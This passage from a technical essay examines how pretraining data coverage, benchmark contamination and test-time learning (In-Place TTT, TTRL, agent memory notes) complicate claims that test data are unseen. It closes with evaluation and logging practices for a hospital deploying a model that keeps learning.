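4. Applying the classifiers to the whole collection gave LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. They left out the remaining 64% of the collection as too uncertain.
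5. They cleaned the test sets in the same way. Of 1,000 images that they checked in one set of paintings, 101 were natural.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of about 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
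| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The number of training images is the same in every row, so the 23-point difference between the first two rows must come from what the images show. The model trained only on natural images scored 22.0% on the original rendition tests, where stray photographs raised its score. The true figure for a model trained without any drawings may be slightly below 17.8%, because a classifier with 98% precision lets some drawings into the training set.

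The abstract's conclusion that training on web-scale data creates only an "illusion" of OOD generalization is too strong. The tests have hundreds of classes, so guessing would score about 1% or less, but a model trained almost entirely on photographs scored 17.8%. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given score. Relative to accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP trained only on natural images was as robust on unusual photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, as CLIP trained on the full mixture.

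These experiments used one architecture (ViT-B/32), between 4 and 57 million training images, and one type of shift. The original CLIP was trained on 400 million images. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images were about 40% as accurate as models trained on an equally large random sample, at every size tested. This is some evidence that more photographs won't close the gap, but the result may not hold at hundreds of millions or billions of images. It also may not hold for a change of stain, which is very different from a change from photographs to drawings.

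In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on photographs and several artistic styles and tested it on sketches of selected classes. Their main results held with three types of image network architecture, other base datasets, and another training loss.

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs, almost exclusively | 19.5% |
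| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Other styles accounted for 10.6 of the 24.8 points between the first and last rows, so CLIP can generalize to a new style if it has learned from enough others. Domain contamination doesn't always raise a score. In the third row, sketches from the test domain slightly lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. If the only patches from D in pretraining showed tumours, a model might similarly learn to associate D's stain with tumours.

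### Similar images and well-learned images

Many recent domain generalization methods start from CLIP and fine-tune it on the source domains. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compares two explanations for why these methods succeed on the DomainBed datasets. The image similarity hypothesis is that a model does well on a test image if the pretraining data contain a similar image. The alignment hypothesis is that it does well if pretraining has placed the image's embedding near the embedding of its correct label.

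They measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the embedding of a phrase with the correct class name, using embeddings from before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy depended only weakly on similarity to the nearest neighbour but strongly on alignment, ranging from almost zero for badly aligned images to almost perfect for well-aligned ones.

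Teterwak and colleagues then split the images in five datasets at an alignment of 0.21, calling those above it "in-pretraining" and those below it "out-of-pretraining". They excluded images below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the class name often appeared as text in the picture.

| Model | In-pretraining | Out-of-pretraining | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
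| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Trained on the target domain as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks, and MPA averages weights during fine-tuning. CLIPood trailed the model trained on target data by 6.3 points on well-aligned images and by 18.7 points on the others. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP learned in pretraining.

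The names of the two groups are misleading, because the pretraining data may contain images similar to an "out-of-pretraining" image that CLIP learned badly. The alignment score also uses the correct label, so it partly measures whether CLIP could already classify the image correctly. The experiment does show that most of the difference between the groups remained after training on the source domains.

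Some of that difference arises because the badly aligned images are harder, since even the model with target training scored 15 points lower on them. Much of the rest comes from one dataset of wildlife photographs, Terra Incognita. Without it, CLIPood's average gap to the model with target training would be 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on badly aligned ones. CLIPood also gained more over unmodified CLIP on badly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well-aligned ones (5.7), so training on the source data did help.

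The row for unmodified CLIP shows how much CLIPood improves on the pretrained model. Over all images, CLIPood beats ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) by 12.6 points but unmodified CLIP by only 6.6, because ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse.

### Practice on the test task

A language model can improve at a benchmark without seeing any of its questions, by practising questions of the same kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer data to pretraining. To allow for differences in computation, they fitted

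$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained a lot and newer ones little, as expected if the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

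A second experiment makes it unlikely that newer models lead because they memorized test questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the prompt normally doesn't list the answer options, and the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12 and 11 points on the same questions. If newer models had memorized the questions, that should have helped them in both formats.

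Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers didn't ban. They recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This is fair if users will fine-tune the models anyway. But someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it benefits from its earlier practice, so the unadjusted score is more relevant to them.

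### Test questions in other words

Sample contamination is also harder to remove from text than from images. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies of test questions can leave behind paraphrases, parts of solutions, discussions and synthetic data derived from the questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such material is in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They searched all its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which are differently worded examples that teach how to solve a test problem. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition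 site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark. Olmo's developers have since fixed this error.

The duplicate figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds. One of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, which most programmers have already seen solved. The definition of a duplicate also includes more general problems whose solution covers the test problem.

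Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, even though the other half had no duplicates in the added data. When duplicates were as rare as in Olmo's real data, about 4 in 10,000 examples, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. Training on texts that were only similar to the problems had almost no effect. Splitting one benchmark into training and test halves therefore shows little about how a model handles new kinds of problem, even when no test problem has leaked.

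The experiment shows what contamination could do, but not that Olmo's published MuSR score was too high, because the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The related benchmark that didn't improve was also unlikely to reveal a broader gain in reasoning, because it was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%.

### Unseen at which stage?

Large models go through several stages of training, each with its own data, so a single line between seen and unseen is too crude. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose to define OOD separately for each stage. An input $x$ is OOD for stage $k$ if it is unlikely under that stage's data distribution, for example if

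$$p_k(x)<\tau_k$$

for some threshold $\tau_k$. It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters for the task. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered both the code and the format, while the later training on instructions did not cover the format. If the model fails, it probably has the knowledge and needs practice in following such instructions.

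The same idea applies to the hospitals. Suppose an organization pretrained a network on unlabelled slides from A, B, C and D, and the supplier fine-tuned it on labelled slides from A, B and C.

| Test hospital | In pretraining | In fine-tuning | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with new slides | Yes | Yes | ID generalization |
| D | Yes, without labels | No | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
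| E | No | No | Domain generalization |

A paper that mentions only the fine-tuning data would put D and E in the same category. The table also helps diagnose failures of the classifier. If the classifier works at D but fails at E, adding unlabelled slides from E to the pretraining data is a reasonable first step.

The definition doesn't specify the threshold or which stages matter, and both are difficult to choose. With a strict enough threshold, almost any input is OOD for some stage. Estimating $p_k(x)$ also requires data from that stage. The proposal therefore classifies each stage's data as fully observable if outsiders have a representative sample, partially observable if they have only summaries or an unrepresentative part, and unobservable if they have nothing. For an unobservable stage, "unseen" still has a defined meaning, but the definition provides no way to check whether an input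 is unseen.

### When coverage is enough

One reply is that users need a model that works, and don't care whether their inputs are new to it. In the textbook's example, if a face recognition system's training data contain billions of people, it hardly matters whether the system could have recognized somebody it had never seen. The CLIP experiments support this view. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point, so a user who needs to classify drawings should want drawings in the training data.

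For hospital D, the reply is right about domain and task contamination. If pretraining included D's older slides, accuracy on new slides from D is still a valid estimate for D's future patients, as long as D keeps the same stain and scanner. Practice on tumour classification during pretraining also helps with those patients. Sample contamination is still a problem for a user who cares only about D, because future patients won't be in the training data and a score on memorized patches will therefore be too high.

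The data also has to cover whatever the user will encounter later. Nobody can collect slides from a scanner that doesn't exist yet, and Wang and colleagues make the same point about facts that arise after training. In such cases, a developer can't replace generalization with more data.

As with other kinds of leakage, whether hospital D is new to the model matters when the supplier uses a test there to predict accuracy at hospital E, or when researchers compare training methods.

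### What to report when the training data are secret

A supplier that can't inspect the pretraining data should not call D "unseen". It can say that it used no slides from D in fine-tuning or model selection, and that the pretraining data are unknown. It should also give the exact version of the pretrained model and the cutoff date of its training data, if the developer gives one.

- **The score before fine-tuning.** This shows how much the pretrained model could already do at D. Every method in a comparison should start from the same weights.

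- **A test on new examples.** Slides that D scans after the pretrained model's release can't be in its training data, although older slides from the same laboratory can. *Task Contamination* (2023) uses dates in a similar way, by separating benchmarks that existed before the collection of a language model's training data from later ones. A lower score on later benchmarks isn't proof of contamination, because they may be harder.

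- **The scope of any search for overlap.** *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) is a good model here. It compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning, and lists which parts of each text it compared. Such a search covers only the data in it, so a clean result for fine-tuning data is no evidence about pretraining.

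- **The same experiment with an open model.** If a method also beats its baseline when it starts from a network whose training data contain nothing from D, secret coverage of D can't explain that gain. The open network may be weaker, so its accuracy doesn't predict that of the secret one.

Measuring how unusual the test data are is a weaker way to judge whether a model has seen them. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and scored 33 other datasets by how far their images and class names differed from ImageNet's. Performance after fine-tuning was worse on more distant datasets, with a correlation of −0.76. But the score doesn't measure distance from CLIP's pretraining data, so a high score doesn't show that a dataset was unseen.

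Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet. Its accuracy on DomainNet's sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had the same additional training without the forgetting. On ImageNet-Sketch, another sketch dataset, the difference was only 0.8 points, so CLIP had not forgotten sketches in general. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets was also 4.2 points lower. A supplier could use such a model as a stress test, but not as a substitute for one that was never trained on the domain.

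## Language models that keep learning while in use

Suppose hospital D also uses a language model to draft reports from its pathologists' findings. On Monday a pathologist tells the model that D gives tumour sizes in millimetres, and on Friday the model uses millimetres without a reminder. The model was deployed all week, but Monday's message affected Friday's report just as training data would have.

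Whether such a model is in development or deployment therefore depends on which output we ask about. The message was a deployment input for Monday's report but development data for Friday's, because it helped shape the system that wrote Friday's report. Niu and colleagues similarly define a system as learning at test time if feedback changes a stored state that the running system then reuses. The temporary values that a network computes while writing an answer don't count, although they affect the next word.

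### What changes, for how long, and in response to what

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, the text that the model can currently read | A correction earlier in the conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | The user's messages |
| External memory | Notes in a database | Until someone deletes or replaces them | Results of actions, or the model's own judgement |
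| A small set of weights | Adaptation to a long document | Until the document ends | The next word of the document |
| All weights | Practice on unlabelled problems | As long as the operator keeps the new weights | Agreement among the model's own answers |

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) orders such changes by how long they last. Revised answers last only for the task, weight updates last for a session, and changes to notes, tools and instructions accumulate. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the operator can change how long each kind is kept. For example, a hospital could delete all notes every night or keep updated weights for years.

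### In-Place Test-Time Training, step by step

Test-time training on images needs an extra task, such as predicting rotation, but a language model can train by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in the text it is given. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to adapt a language model to a document while the model processes it.

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention block, which combines information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP uses two matrices to turn a token's representation into a list of numbers $z$, then multiplies $z$ by a third matrix $W$ to get its output. Feng and colleagues change only $W$, in some of the layers:

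1. Process a chunk of the document with the current $W$. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best.
2. Give each token $t$ in the chunk a target $v_t$. In the simplest version, this is the embedding of the next token. The experiments used a learned mix of the embeddings of nearby tokens.
3. Take one gradient step on the loss $-\sum_t v_t\cdot Wz_t$, which moves each output towards its target:
$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\sum_t v_t z_t^\top.$$
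4. Process the next chunk with the new $W$.
5. Restore the original $W$ at the end of the document.

The model processes each chunk before learning from it, so no token can influence its own prediction. When a later token produces the numbers $z'$, the update changes the MLP's output by

$$\eta\sum_t v_t\,(z_t\cdot z').$$

Suppose the document contains the phrase "scanner Orion", and "scanner" appears again several pages later. If $z_t\cdot z'$ is 2 for the two occurrences and $\eta$ is 0.1, the output gains 0.2 times the embedding of "Orion", which makes "Orion" a more likely next word. For an unrelated word, $z_t\cdot z'$ is close to zero and the output barely changes. If the target had been the current token instead of the next one, the update would have made "scanner" more likely to be repeated. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this result, assuming that different tokens have nearly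 orthogonal embeddings and that unrelated tokens have no effect on average.

A model needs further training before it can use these updates well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 35 billion more tokens. Their baseline received the same extra training but no updates during use. The table shows accuracy in percent on RULER, which tests whether models can find and use information in long texts.

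| Length in tokens | Baseline | In-Place TTT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 | −0.5 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 95.6 | +1.5 |
| 16,000 | 92.1 | 92.7 | +0.6 |
| 32,000 | 88.7 | 89.3 | +0.6 |
| 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 | +4.4 |
| 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 | +2.2 |
| 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 | +2.2 |

The advantage peaks at 4.4 points with 64,000 tokens and falls to 2.2 points at both longer lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length.

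*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) instead compared In-Place TTT with the original released versions of four models, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Average RULER accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points lower with In-Place TTT. On three of the models, however, the extra training alone lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.7 points, perhaps because it used at most 2 billion tokens. Compared with models given the same extra training, In-Place TTT scored between 2.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher. Feng and colleagues also found small differences at these lengths, between −0.5 and +1.5 points, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

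Ouyang and colleagues' method uses the model's internal state at the next token as the target and computes a single correction from the prompt before the model answers. It beat the released models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on average.

### Learning from agreement on unlabelled problems

Unlike a document's next words, the answer to an unlabelled mathematics problem isn't in the data. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), treats the model's most common answer as correct. The model answers each problem 64 times. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise, and training on 32 of the answers makes the rewarded ones more likely. *TTRL* trains on all the test problems repeatedly, then reports accuracy on the same problems.

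After training, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from this kind of training across seven models and five benchmarks.

TTRL has access to every test question before it gives its final answers, so these experiments are closer to unsupervised domain adaptation than to the setting of a service that must answer each question as it arrives. A fair comparison would give other methods the same access.

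Training a model on its own majority vote can raise accuracy without teaching it to solve anything new. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 60% of problems, but only 40% of individual answers are right. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%. On the other 40% of problems, it removes any correct minority answers. Zuo and colleagues reported accuracy above the initial majority vote, so some of the majorities must have changed from wrong to right during training.

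Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three models' performance on individual problems. They classified 44.5% of problems as already solvable before training and 0.7% as newly learned, while performance fell on 21.6%. For a small Llama model on the MATH-500 mathematics problems, performance fell on 53.8% of problems although average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Unless these figures come from different points in training, the model must still have answered many of those problems correctly some of the time, because always failing on them would have limited its accuracy to 46.2%. Lin and colleagues' description of these problems as "corrupted from correct to incorrect" is therefore too strong, but average accuracy can rise while performance falls on many problems.

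They propose the flip rate as a warning signal that needs no labels. It is the share of problems whose most common answer changes from one training step to the next. It rises early and falls as the model settles on its answers, often before accuracy visibly drops. But it also falls when the model settles on correct answers, so a low flip rate is only a reason to check whether the answers are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable.

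### Notes instead of weight updates

An agent can also keep its weights fixed and store what it learns as text. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a small research prototype that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. One call to a language model examines the screen and updates lists of guesses and confirmed observations, and another chooses the next move. A database stores the lists, and a program inserts them into later prompts, so they remain available after the original events no longer fit in the context.

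The first version solved two levels. The second added a judge, another call to a language model, which scored the agent's knowledge of each topic from 1 to 10. At a score of 8, the observations became permanent facts. This version solved no levels. The agent misread changes on the screen and wrote false but consistent notes, which the judge scored highly. The judge received only the notes and a scoring guide, so it couldn't check them against the game. TTRL has a similar weakness, because agreement among answers doesn't show that they are true.

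A person can read and correct a note, unlike a weight update. People may also write better notes than language models do. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

### Persistence as the dividing line

Hou and colleagues distinguish continual learning from extra computation at inference, when a model produces answers, by whether the effects persist. Extra computation may improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged, whereas continual learning stores information in the system that affects its later behaviour. For example, sampling 64 answers and reporting the most common one is only computation, but TTRL counts as continual learning because it also uses the vote to update the model's weights.

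Conversation memory is harder to classify. Monday's message about millimetres could reach a later report in three ways:

- The conversation is still open, and the message is in the context. It has outlasted one reply but not the conversation.
- The assistant saved a note, which a new conversation retrieves. This is learning by Hou and colleagues' criterion.
- The pathologist reopens Monday's conversation on Friday, and the software reloads the text. Hou and colleagues list dialogue history as a form of memory, so this would seem to count as well, although nothing has happened except that the software stored a transcript.

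The criterion is precise only if it specifies what the change must outlast, such as a message, a conversation or a document. Saying only that the system "learns" is less clear. In-Place TTT changes weights, but its changes disappear at the end of the document, while a one-line note can last for years.

Hou and colleagues also require the system to drive its own learning, so they exclude rule files that people edit, even though these files persist and affect the system's behaviour. This distinction matters for a theory of learning, but a hospital has to test the system after a rule changes, whether a person or the system wrote the rule.

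### Why better prediction doesn't show lasting learning

Researchers often evaluate test-time training by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Perplexity* that lower perplexity on the next passage is weak evidence of memory. Neighbouring passages share a topic, names and style, so a model can predict the next one better without having stored any particular fact in a usable form.

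To show the difference, they gave three Qwen3 models sentences containing invented access codes and made one small weight update for each sentence. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code. The loss on the correct answer had fallen by about 0.5 to 0.7, but no model produced the right code in any of its 48 tests. A fall of 0.7 doubles the answer's probability, for example from 0.1% to 0.2%, so a model that always picks the most likely word will still give a different answer.

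A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9%, or 54.2% when the question used different words, but the share of unrelated tests the model passed fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. The experiment used a simple update method, and other methods may do better, but it shows that neither lower loss nor successful recall is enough evidence of a useful memory.

Song and colleagues therefore propose testing later behaviour directly. For the rule about millimetres, the tests could be:

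| Test | What hospital D does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without the context | Starts a new conversation and requests a report | The report uses centimetres |
| Paraphrase | Asks which unit the laboratory uses for the size of a lesion | The model knows the rule only in its original wording |
| Retention | Repeats the request after a week of other work | The rule has disappeared |
| Locality | Asks unrelated questions from before the update | Answers that should stay the same have changed |
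| Conflicting facts | Tells the model that D now uses centimetres | The model follows the old rule or mixes the two |

They also recommend comparing a weight update with an explicit memory that stores the same information. When they corrected an access code, the model with the small weight update produced neither the old nor the new code in any of 72 tests, while the model with a memory that replaced the old entry gave only the new code in 68. Explicit memory can also fail, since a simple text search that found the right entry in all 48 easy cases never ranked it first among misleading paraphrases.

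Song and colleagues classify the evidence for In-Place TTT and TTRL as showing adaptation to a current text or task, not lasting memory. The original experiments mainly measured such adaptation, so this is not a criticism of them, but they don't support the claim that an assistant will remember its users.

### What an evaluation before release covers

An accuracy measured before release describes the initial model. If the model keeps its updates, the system that D uses in March may have different weights or notes from the one that the supplier tested in January. Hoeffding's inequality can't extend the January result to the March system, because it applies to the model that produced the test answers. Ten hospitals that start with identical copies will have ten different systems after a few months.

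The supplier can still test a model that resets to its initial weights after every document, because the initial model and its update rule together form one fixed procedure. A test on independent documents measures this procedure's accuracy, provided the updates are switched on.

If changes accumulate across documents, the supplier has to rehearse whole sequences of use, and each sequence counts as only one observation. Even if none of 20 independent rehearsals fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14%, because $0.86^{20}\approx 0.05$. This bound also assumes that D's reports, corrections and users resemble those in the rehearsals.

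### Research prototypes and products

The weight-updating results above come from benchmarks, not deployed products. Most of the deployed practices that Hou and colleagues describe leave the weights unchanged. They include rule files in coding assistants such as Cline and Aider, revised system prompts, and growing collections of tools. People make many of these changes by hand. Chen and colleagues likewise find that changes during deployment are the most widely used form of self-improvement, but caution that outsiders know about the most advanced industrial work only from what companies publish.

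A buyer therefore can't use a research paper, or the word "memory" in a product description, to work out what a product changes. Hospital D should ask the supplier whether conversations change the context, stored notes or weights, whether other customers share the changes, and whether D can switch them off.

### What to log, reset and re-test

1. Log every lasting change, with the input and feedback that caused it. For each report, also record the version of the weights and the notes that the model retrieved. Without the notes, D may be unable to reproduce an error even if it has the right weights.

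2. Choose a reset point for each kind of information. Details about one patient should disappear after that patient's report, while the rule about millimetres should remain. Restoring old weights doesn't delete notes, so D needs a way to reset both.

3. When deleting a false note, find the conclusions that the model drew from it. In Arjmandi's agent, accepted observations became the basis for later learning, so deleting only the original error could leave its consequences in place.

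4. Re-test individual cases as well as the average. If an update corrects 10 reports out of 200 and spoils 10 others, average accuracy stays the same. Compare each answer with that of the initial model, and have a pathologist check the differences.

5. Run the tests on a temporary copy and discard it afterwards. Otherwise the model may store the test questions or the pathologists' corrections, and the next test will measure its memory of this one.

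6. Re-test after a fixed number of changes, and before any note or skill reaches another hospital. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator can roll back a bad weight update, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads.

7. Include tasks that the model should refuse and abilities that D rarely uses. Chen and colleagues cite work in which self-changing agents lost abilities and became less safe without any attacker, so a clean security log is not enough.
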